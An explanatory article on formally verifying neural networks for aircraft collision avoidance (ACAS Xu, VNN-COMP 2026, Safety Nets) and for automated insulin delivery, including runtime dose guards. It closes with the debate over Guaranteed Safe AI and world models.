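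*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the raw calculation fills hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers reduced the horizontal table for ACAS Xu by a factor of about 180, it took more than 2 GB, and the system would need at least 4 GiB of memory. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB. An early set of 45 ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 adjustable numbers each, would fit into roughly 2.3 MB at four bytes per number. But a network only approximates the table, and a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid. The stochastic optimisation used to train the network gives no assurance about where its errors lie.

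### Constraint solving and bounds

To prove a property of a network, a program has to reason about all the inputs in a range at once. The ACAS Xu networks consist of units that multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and apply a function called ReLU. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such units are enough to calculate the distance between two numbers:

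|x₁ − x₂| = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the specification requires the output never to exceed 1.5. The property is true because two numbers in that range are at most 1 apart. But testing a million pairs would not prove it, since infinitely many others would remain untested.

One way to prove it is constraint solving. The solver treats the network as a set of equations and looks for a counterexample, which here is an input in the range with an output above 1.5. It considers two cases for each ReLU unit. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs zero, so a counterexample would need x₁ − x₂ to exceed 1.5, which is impossible. The other case fails in the same way. Since no counterexample exists, the property holds for every input in the range. According to Christensen and colleagues, Reluplex, from 2017, was the first solver of this type built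 specifically for deep neural networks. Its creators used it to prove properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, and two cases per unit would give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

Newer programs begin with a quick estimate of the output's range, called bound propagation. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so the sum of the two is at most 2. This bound is valid but too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5, because the calculation treats the units separately, without accounting for the fact that they can't both be positive.

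Splitting the problem into cases restores that information. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂, and if x₁ < x₂, it is x₂ − x₁. Both are at most 1, so a single split reduces the bound from 2 to the true maximum. In a large network, the program calculates bounds for each case, drops the cases in which the bounds prove the property, and splits only the rest. This strategy, called branch and bound, usually avoids most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations, because many units are always positive or always negative within a small range of inputs.

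The strongest programs also replace the plain intervals with straight-line bounds. If z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and ReLU(−z) is at most (1 − z)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, so this method finds the true maximum without any split. The method is not always this accurate, because the individual bounds can be loose. At z = 0 the first line gives 0.5 although the unit's output is zero, and in a network with many layers such gaps accumulate until the program has to split.

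### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared these programs every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, while *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed seven.

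For each problem, a tool gets a network, a property and a time limit, and must prove the property or find a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on GPUs.

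Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It had no recorded wrong answers, so at least in this competition, its AI-written code did not make its results less reliable.

The ACAS Xu problems show how much the field has advanced. The 186 problems cover ten properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each. When researchers first tried them, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner solved many in only about two seconds. The table compares these problems with some of the others.

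| Networks | Adjustable numbers in each | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Image classifier, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Image classifiers, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |

A network's size appears to be a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet the winner solved every VGGNet16 problem. Some of these problems allowed only one pixel to change, and others allowed slight changes to all 150,528 input values. Transformers, which are also used in chatbots, contain more complicated functions than ReLU, whose bounds are easier to keep tight. Of the 209 problems the winner did not solve, 206 involved networks that classify images or detect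 objects in them.

The 94% depends on which problems were chosen, so it does not estimate how often verification would succeed in practice. For several sets of problems, the creators removed the cases that a simple method could solve. Other problems were easy, and a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple solved 46% of the total. A problem also counts as solved when a tool shows that the network fails, as happened with 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems.

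Even networks trained to be easy to verify are provably robust on only some images. The best one in a new set of problems classified 84% of test photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of the photographs that the answer was correct and would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding network had 57% accuracy and a proof for 35% of the images.

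### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The organisers recorded 1,135 wrong answers in the main track. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an unfinished tool whose developer reported that a last-minute bug had spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers, nnenum 58 and SuperSimple 14. The winner had one, on a set of problems in which the creators had hidden counterexamples. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, but only a false proof would make an unsafe network look safe.

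Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a proved property turned out to be false. The competition provides some of this data, but the organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, so they can reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the 200 vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all of them, while the overall winner proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. However, the problems' creators had removed the images for which an attack easily found one, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

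One set of 100 problems has known answers because its creator built the networks from logic puzzles he had already solved. The winning verifier answered all 100 correctly. Even if these problems were a random sample of those encountered in practice, this result would show only that the verifier's error rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

Some answers that the competition counts as proofs also rest on sampling. SobolBox tries many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". Under the competition's scoring, a tool that guesses gains points on average if it is right more than 94% of the time. SobolBox correctly reported that 204 properties held, including 115 for ACAS Xu, and gave two wrong answers. For a regulator, such a result would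 be statistical evidence rather than proof.

A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, since anyone can run the network on it. Researchers have begun to write verifiers that also output a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Users would then need to trust only the simpler program. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

### Rounding errors

Rounding is another source of disagreement. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right but 1 if the subtraction is done first. Two computers that add a network's terms in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs, which can change the recommended advisory when two advisories have nearly equal scores.

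In earlier years, the organisers allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance. Contradictory answers could then both count as correct. In the two-unit example, suppose the specification requires the output never to exceed 1. One tool can prove this for all inputs between 0 and 1, while another can submit the counterexample x₁ = 1.00001 and x₂ = 0, which gives an output of 1.00001. The first input is outside the permitted range, but a small tolerance would allow it.

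Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on this input with a fixed version of a reference program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that claimed a proof.

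The rule makes the scoring repeatable, but it can't establish how a network will behave on other hardware, because the reference program rounds too. A proof for an aircraft would have to cover the arithmetic of the aircraft's own computer. One tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, and it came third with no wrong answers on record.

### How often a property fails

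A counterexample proves that a property fails somewhere, which may be in a situation that almost never occurs. To judge the risk, an engineer needs to know how often the network will meet such inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, combine proof with probability to answer this question. They assume that the inputs vary around a typical value according to a bell curve, as they might with sensor noise, and divide the range of inputs into boxes. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the property holds throughout or fails throughout. The probability that the property holds must then lie between two limits:

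lower limit = total probability of the boxes proved safe

upper limit = 1 − total probability of the boxes proved unsafe

The gap between the limits comes from boxes that contain both safe and unsafe inputs, and the program keeps dividing the most probable of these. Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks on one property, which concerns the score for "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre needed). For one network, the method took 47 seconds to show that the property holds with a probability between 98.5% and 100%. For another, the probability was between 91.3% and 97.9%, so that network violates the property at least 2.1% of the time under the assumed noise.

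Sampling reaches similar limits with far less work. About 200 random inputs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1.5%, the same upper limit as the boxes gave for the first network. The limits from the boxes are certain if the bell curve correctly represents the operating conditions, and sampling depends on the same curve. The boxes also become less useful as the number of inputs grows. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs instead of five, the gap between the limits ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points.

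### Safety Nets

None of these methods shows that a network gives the same advice as the table everywhere. The ten ACAS Xu properties describe reasonable behaviour in certain situations, so a network could satisfy all of them and still differ from the table elsewhere. The table has a finite number of entries, so Christensen and colleagues test the network on every one and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. They call the combination of network and stored corrections a Safety Net.

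The researchers built two systems that combine neural networks with a list of corrections, one for a simplified open-source version of the horizontal system and one for the vertical. The horizontal grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, or 53,792 points, for each of 40 combinations of time to closest approach (eight values) and previous advisory (five values). Each combination has its own small network. The vertical grid has 65 altitude differences, 39 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 41 times, or 4,053,465 points, for each of nine previous advisories. In flight, a program would first look for the situation in the list of corrections and use the network only if the situation was not listed.

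| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Correct before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The team trained and tested each network on the same data, which is harmless here because the test covers every case in the table. It would be a serious mistake for a sepsis model, which a hospital tests on a sample to predict its errors on other patients. Because a score over every case is exact, the team could also train each network five times and keep the best version without the spurious gain that comes from picking the best of twenty medical models on a sample. The random seed affects how many corrections the system has to store,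 but not the advice it finally gives at a grid point.

An earlier method, which Mathieu Damour and colleagues published in 2021, gave a different kind of guarantee. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the team divided the input range into boxes whose edges were neighbouring values in the table. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that every advisory the network could give there was consistent with the table. If the proof failed, the system stored the table's entries for that box. A quick bounding method handled the easy boxes, and slower solvers, including Reluplex, handled the rest.

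These proofs cover the infinitely many situations inside each box, but they were practical only for a small part of the problem. The team fixed both aircraft's speeds and set the time to closest approach to zero seconds, which left 304,000 boxes. The networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time. They were much larger, at 122 MB and 218 MB for the two best designs, though the lists of corrections took only 162 kB and 39 kB.

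### What "100% correct" means

Christensen and colleagues state that their Safety Nets guarantee "100% correct outputs across the entire discretized input space". This is true as worded, because "discretized" limits the claim to the grid points. They also state that testing on every possible scenario ensures accurate outputs in real-world applications. This goes too far, because real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point.

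The system moves each situation to the nearest grid point. The bearings in the horizontal grid are 9 degrees apart, so this can change the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 21,000 feet, that is equivalent to shifting the aircraft about 1,650 feet, or half a kilometre, to one side.

With its original table, ACAS X instead covers the gaps by interpolating between the scores at neighbouring points. Suppose that at point A a climb scores 10 and a descent 9, while at point B a climb scores 0 and a descent 6, with higher scores better. An aircraft is 40% of the way from A to B. Interpolation gives the climb 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and the descent 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.8, so ACAS X would advise a descent. The Safety Net would move the aircraft to A, the nearest point, and advise a climb. The two systems agree at A and B but can give opposite advice between them. The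 team acknowledges this difference and leaves a guarantee for the space between grid points to future work.

ACAS X also needs the scores for other purposes. Because sensors are imperfect, it averages the scores over the positions where the other aircraft might be. It adjusts them to discourage descents near the ground, and it compares them when more than one aircraft is a threat. The Safety Nets were trained to give only the best advisory, which made them more accurate but discarded the scores. A complete system would need another way to do these things, and the test over all grid points would not cover that addition.

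The simplified problem is also much smaller than the real one. In the horizontal version, both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid for the full system would have about 1.2 billion points per network in the horizontal case and 130 million in the vertical. They warn that the sizes they report don't predict those of a real system.

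This weakens the comparison with 4 GiB, the memory needed for the real system's table of scores. The Safety Nets replace a far smaller table and keep only the best advisory from each entry. A plain list of those advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Each list is smaller than the corresponding Safety Net and would give the same advice without a neural network. The team estimates that a more compact format would shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the vertical list to 17 MiB.

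Compression would matter more at full scale. With the same division into 40 and 9 networks, the plain lists would take about 45 GiB and 1.1 GiB, too much for a computer with 512 MB. Whether Safety Nets would fit depends on how many errors the networks made on the harder problem, which nobody has measured. Testing the networks on every point would still be feasible, since one machine running at the speed the team measured on a workstation would take about 11 days to test 48 billion horizontal points.

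The list of errors also depends on how the computer rounds. The team compiled it on a workstation, and an aircraft computer that adds numbers in a different order could make a mistake that isn't on it. Engineers can rule this out by repeating the test on the aircraft's own hardware. For the simplified systems, the whole test takes about half an hour at workstation speed. The test has an advantage over proofs that assume exact arithmetic because it runs the actual program on the computer that will be used in flight.

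### The evidence for the table itself

Even at the grid points, "correct" means only that the advice matches the table. If the table contains a dangerous advisory, the Safety Net reproduces it. Dynamic programming finds the best table for the designers' model, which simplifies how aircraft and pilots behave. The designers of collision-avoidance systems therefore test their tables in simulated encounters, just as hospitals recalculate the dose of a radiotherapy plan with a more accurate model.

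Counting real collisions would take far too long. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years at today's level of traffic. A simulation can start with two aircraft close together, so near misses are common enough to count. The encounters come from a statistical model. For ACAS X, researchers fitted such models to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of each model draws the starting positions and speeds, and the other determines how they change from moment to moment. The model preserves relationships between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes.

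The evidence that the table is safe is therefore statistical. It depends on whether the simulated encounters resemble real ones, so Katz and colleagues also consider flight tests essential and call for the models to be kept up to date. It also depends on how pilots respond to advisories. Proof that the software had chosen the right advisory would not have prevented the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which happened after the crew of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory.

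For new types of aircraft, such as air taxis, there may be too few recorded flights to build an encounter model. Designers then have to rely on expert judgement about how these aircraft will fly. If the experts are wrong, a poor table can still perform well in simulation, and testing the network at every grid point would not reveal the mistake.

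## Neural networks that dose insulin

Engineers could compare a collision-avoidance network with a finite table of advisories, but nobody can write such a table for insulin, because the right dose depends on how one person's body will respond over the next few hours. People with type 1 diabetes no longer make insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood, and some wear a device that doses it automatically. Researchers have begun to put neural networks into these devices and surround them with simpler programs whose behaviour they can verify by proof.

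### The control loop and its two harms

In an automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, a sensor under the skin estimates blood glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm works out how much insulin the wearer needs, and a pump delivers it. The algorithm adjusts later doses as new readings reflect the effect of earlier ones. The pump gives a slow background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, mostly to cover meals.

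The usual target is a glucose level between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too little insulin lets glucose rise above this range, which damages organs over years, and a severe lack of insulin can kill within days. Too much insulin pushes glucose below the range, which can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death within hours. The American Diabetes Association recommends spending at least 70% of the time in range and less than 4% below it.

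A device can treat high glucose with more insulin, but it cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, explain that commercial devices also cannot deliver glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose, because no suitable form of it stays usable for long enough. After an overdose, the wearer has to eat or drink something sugary. Injected insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working and can stay active for seven hours, so an overdose may be in the body long before the sensor shows its effect.

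*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes two kinds of algorithm for dosing insulin. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller reacts to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. Model predictive control uses a model of the patient's body to predict glucose and chooses the insulin dose accordingly. It can act before glucose rises, but it needs that model and more computing power.

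### A network trained to copy a controller

In 2023, Boris Kovatchev and his colleagues at the University of Virginia tested a Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, a network they had trained to imitate their own predictive controller. The original controller uses differential equations to model the body's metabolism. Fifteen adults used the network and the original controller for 20 hours each at a hotel, in random order. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that their blood glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. The network needed about a sixth as much computation, so it could run on a small processor inside a pump.

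One percentage point of 20 hours is 12 minutes. Each person tried both controllers, so differences between people could not favour either one, but a person's own results also vary from day to day. If we assume, for illustration, that the difference between two such days has a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for 15 people is about 5.5 points either way. The network could then be up to 6 or 7 points worse than the original or up to 4 or 5 points better. A large loss of glucose control is therefore unlikely, at least for similar people in similar conditions.

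The trial reveals very little about rare harm because 15 people used the network for 20 hours each, a total of only 300 hours. Even if nobody had a severe low in that time, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one per 100 hours, or about one every four days. A controller that caused one severe low per person per year would cause none in a trial of this size about 97% of the time. To show that the rate is below one per person per year, researchers would need about 26,300 hours without a severe low, or more than 1,300 sessions of 20 hours.

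The participants were also at lower risk than many future users. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2023), they had to be already using a commercial automated system. The trial excluded people who had lost consciousness or had a seizure from low glucose in the previous 12 months, and people who had recently had ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

Researchers can test the imitation without patients by running both controllers on the same records and comparing the doses. The original controller then serves as the specification, as the table did for the aircraft networks. The Virginia group's next network took up 11 kilobytes, down from about 3,500 for the previous version. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, reports that 99% of the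 network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original controller's. If a controller issues a dose every five minutes, the other 1% comes to about three doses a day, and those could be wrong by any amount above 0.032 units. The network never deviated when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. This is reassuring, but agreement should be easiest there, since a controller would normally stop insulin at that level.

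*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a later trial in which six adults used this network at home for a week. They did not tell the device about meals, and their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time and below range 1.6% of the time. The research group has planned longer tests, and TrialX lists one with two four-week phases.

A network trained only to imitate a controller cannot outperform it. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists another Virginia trial, with 16 participants, that adds a dosing component trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions, usually in simulation, and keeps the behavior that earns the highest score. The component has no original controller whose doses it should match, so comparing doses will not reveal a strategy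 that scores well in the simulator but would harm a real person.

### A guard on every dose

A runtime guard can limit the damage from a bad network even if no one understands the network. One common design is the Simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller normally runs the system and a simpler baseline controller takes over when the advanced one is about to enter a state from which the baseline could not recover. The guard only has to ensure that the baseline controller can still recover.

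For insulin, the baseline controller's strongest action is to stop the pump. A dose is therefore recoverable if glucose would stay at a safe level even with no further insulin. A simple guard can check this with three numbers: the current glucose G, the insulin still active in the body, and the patient's sensitivity S, which is how far one unit lowers glucose. If the guard must keep predicted glucose at 80 mg/dL or above, then

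largest permitted dose = (G − 80)/S − active insulin, or zero if the result is negative

Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50. The patient took 3 units two hours ago, and insulin wears off evenly over six hours, so 2 units are still active. The network proposes another 1.5 units. The combined 3.5 units would lower glucose by 175, to 25 mg/dL, which could be fatal. The guard limits the new dose to (200 − 80)/50 − 2 = 0.4 units, after which glucose should fall to 80.

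Without the term for active insulin, the guard would allow 2.4 units and then another 2.4 five minutes later, because the first dose would not yet have lowered the reading. Three such doses could lower glucose by 360 mg/dL. Doctors call this insulin stacking, and *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as the reason fixed rules often fail to prevent delayed harm. The paper's own guard takes the doses the network ranks highest and predicts a glucose curve for each one with each possible meal size. It penalises any dose whose curve goes too low or too high, with limits stricter than 70 and 180 to allow for prediction errors. A learned model makes these predictions, so this guard needs statistical testing too.

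Engineers can prove three properties of the simple guard. It stops insulin whenever the glucose reading is below a threshold, it never permits a dose that takes predicted glucose below 80, and, if they add a fixed maximum dose, it never permits more than that. The proofs cover every possible reading and every dose a network could propose, so they stay valid when developers retrain the network.

All three proofs concern numbers inside the device. If the sensor can be wrong by 15, a reading of 80 may mean a true glucose of 65, and a rule that stops insulin at readings below 70 would leave the pump running. To guarantee that the pump stops whenever true glucose is below 70, the threshold has to be 85, and even then the guarantee holds only if the error never exceeds 15.

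### A guard tested on a harmful network

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) is a complete delivery system built around a guard of this general type. The guard is based on the idea that correct controllers differ only in timing and all give the same total amount of insulin over a long enough period, because people need a certain amount to cover their food. It therefore lets a network give insulin early, before an expected meal, but the network's total over the last three hours may exceed that of a simple PID controller by at most three hours' worth of background insulin.

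At a background rate of 0.8 units an hour, the network can give up to 2.4 units more insulin than the PID controller would have. If it has already given 2 extra units and its next dose would add another, the guard allows only 0.4 units of that addition. If the expected meal never comes, the glucose that the liver keeps releasing should use up the surplus over the next three hours.

The team tested the guard on 21 simulated patients. The table shows the average share of time in range.

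| Simulated patients | PID controller alone | Network alone | Network with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

Adults and children kept nearly 90% of the network's advantage over the PID controller, while adolescents lost almost all of it. The researchers then multiplied the network's doses by ten. Without the guard, every simulated patient spent the whole time below 70 mg/dL. With the guard, they averaged 78% of the time in range, which meets the recommended 70%. This average does not show whether the patients met the team's stated goal, a 4% limit on time below range, because time in range does not separate lows from highs.

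A second check compares the device's calculations with the patient's measured glucose. If glucose falls faster than the recent insulin can explain, by 30 mg/dL an hour or more, the system stops the pump. Exercise or a needle that has hit a vein can cause such a fall. After two hours, the system alerts the wearer and hands over control. This check can detect that the guard's assumptions about the patient have failed, but by then some of the insulin is already in the body.

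Venugopalan and colleagues proved key functions correct with Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against its specification. Their dosing function has 25 lines, whereas the equivalent in a popular open-source system has 1,192 lines and 90 branches. Rewriting the code for the proof uncovered nine bugs, all in parts that had seemed less critical than the core dosing algorithms, such as user settings, but that affected dosing in subtle ways. The team then translated the verified code back by hand, line by line, and added tests to catch copying errors.

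The proof concerns the wearer's true glucose, which no program can read, so the team represented it with a variable that exists only in the proof. The proof assumes that the sensor's error stays within the manufacturer's stated limits and that the sensor, the pump hardware and the phone's operating system work correctly. There is much less evidence from real use. Of the seven participants, six used only the low-glucose alerts, and one used the full system to deliver insulin.

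### More insulin must never predict higher glucose

A predictive controller uses a model of the patient to choose insulin doses. If the model predicts that insulin raises glucose, the controller may give insulin to someone whose glucose is already too low. Kushner and colleagues checked three small networks for this error. Each used the last 30 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses to predict glucose an hour later. The team trained them on records from adults and adolescents with type 1 diabetes.

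The first network was an ordinary one with two layers of eight units. The second processed glucose and insulin separately in its first layer. The third had the same structure as the second, but its weights were restricted so that more insulin could never raise the predicted glucose. The three were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 46, 47 and 46 mg/dL respectively, and between 61% and 63% of each network's predictions were within 20% of the true value.

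Under the restriction, every weight on an insulin input must be negative or zero, and every later weight on the path to the output must be positive or zero. If the first weight is −2 and the next is 3, an extra unit of insulin can only lower the prediction, by at most 2 × 3 = 6. If the second weight were −3, the extra insulin would raise the prediction. Whenever a training step produced a weight with the wrong sign, the program set that weight to zero.

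The team checked each of the three networks by comparing two copies of it. Both copies received the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was up to 0.1 units higher in the second. A constraint solver like those used on the collision-avoidance networks bounded the difference between their outputs for all glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL that changed by at most 25 mg/dL every five minutes. It proved that the third network never predicted higher glucose from more insulin. The other two sometimes predicted glucose about 25 mg/dL higher for an extra 0.1 units.

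Some of the solver's counterexamples were unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the check with 10,800 glucose sequences from patients' records. The violations were nearly as large. In one sequence, glucose had fallen from 81 to 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The second network predicted that it would be 181 an hour later, and 208 if the patient had received 0.1 units more insulin. The last reading had dropped by 29 in five minutes, more than the researchers' limit for a plausible change, so it may have been a sensor fault, but devices have to handle those too.

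Kushner and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the error from mealtimes. People take a large dose before eating, and the food then raises their glucose, but the networks had no information about meals. The team had removed sequences with a meal between the inputs and the prediction, but this evidently wasn't enough. The sepsis model had similarly used doctors' orders as signs of disease. Here, though, the correct direction of insulin's effect is known from physiology, so a proof could reveal a fault that didn't show in the accuracy scores.

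The property is still weak, because a network whose predictions don't depend on insulin at all also satisfies it. The restricted network did respond less to insulin than the other two. Suppose one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL but a network predicts a fall of only 10. The network satisfies the property because it predicts the right direction, but a controller using it to bring a patient from 230 to 130 mg/dL would give 10 units instead of 2, an overdose that could kill the patient.

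Developers can check other properties in the same way. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) lists several requirements for a network that predicts glucose, including a limit on how much the prediction may change between consecutive values. The network had two layers of only eight units each, because larger networks take longer to verify. It was trained on data from simulated patients.

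### Formal proof for device software

Most of the software in an insulin pump is ordinary code, which engineers can verify more easily than a neural network. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose adding formal proof to every stage of the development process that medical-device makers already follow under the standard IEC 62304. Some of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in the proposal, including two co-founders of Assurea and the chief executive and chief technology officer of Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification services.

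At the planning stage, engineers would write down the properties the software must have and keep a register of the assumptions behind them. A program would prove that each unit of code can never divide by zero or read outside its memory. Engineers would also write a contract for each unit that states what it needs from the rest of the program and what it provides, and a prover would check the code against the contract for every permitted input. When the units are combined, a model checker would explore every order in which events can occur, including cases that testers can easily miss, such as a pump that might receive a command to cancel a dose at the moment the dose begins.

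Testing would continue alongside the proofs. At release, the manufacturer would list the properties that remain unproved. During use, monitors would check the assumptions that nobody could confirm beforehand. After an update, engineers would redo only the proofs that the change had invalidated.

The paper is inconsistent about how much formal verification would achieve. Early on, it claims that verification covers every scenario, "leaving nothing to chance". Later it says, correctly, that a proof is only as good as its specification, assumptions and model.

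The strongest precedent for Malhotra and colleagues' process is line 14 of the Paris Métro, whose developers used proof instead of unit testing for the driverless trains' software. They report no faults since the line opened in 1998. Results were mixed for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Formal analysis found five timing faults before launch, but a fault of the same kind later interrupted the probe's operations in flight. Malhotra and colleagues do not report applying their process to a medical device, so its costs and benefits for such devices are still unmeasured.

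AI systems are improving quickly at writing machine-checked proofs, which should reduce the effort this work takes. But someone still has to write the specification, which for an insulin pump has to describe the patient as well as the code.

### A proof needs a model of the patient

There is a wider dispute in AI safety about whether anyone can describe the physical world well enough for proofs to be useful. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that powerful AI systems should act only through a verifier, which would check each output against a safety specification, using a mathematical "world model" to predict the consequences. An insulin guard is a small version of this design, with a safe glucose range as its specification and a set of equations for the patient as its world model.

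In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can guarantee nothing about the world. The Perseverance Mars lander's software came with a proof that it would run as designed, but the proof did not cover the landing. Dickson added that a useful prediction needs detailed data about the starting conditions. Such data are hard to get for insulin dosing. According to Kushner and colleagues, directly measuring the insulin in a patient's blood plasma takes a study with radioactive tracers, and people often fail to record their meals reliably.

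Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software with random inputs, raised two further objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The first is that the networks of current interest, with billions of weights, are far too large to verify. This objection hardly applies to insulin dosing, where a useful network fits into 11 kilobytes. The second is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

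The glucose research supports the second objection. *Characterisation of Optimal Responses to Pulse Inputs in the Bergman Minimal Model* (2017) proves that more insulin always means lower glucose, but only within a well-known set of equations for how the two interact in the body. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* describes a wrapper that keeps a network's predictions close to those of a trusted model, with an artificial pancreas as one of its examples. If the trusted model is wrong about a patient, the wrapper will keep the network's predictions close to the wrong values.

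The simple guard has the same weakness. It allowed 2.4 units of active insulin at a glucose of 200 mg/dL because it assumed each unit would lower glucose by 50, bringing it to 80. If exercise makes the patient 30% more sensitive to insulin, the same amount lowers glucose by 156, to 44 mg/dL, even though the guard's code works as proved.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, agreed that verifying very large networks is impractical but replied that the proposal does not require it. The network can use any method of calculation, provided that it produces a proof with each answer and a simple gatekeeper checks the proof. He also pointed out that every branch of engineering uses simplified models and design rules to deal with a complicated world. That is a fair answer to the claim that models must be complete, but chipmakers can control the material their rules describe, whereas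 a patient's sensitivity to insulin can change during a walk.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann mainly argues that a model can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. For example, it doesn't have to predict a patient's glucose exactly if it gives a range that always contains the true value. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

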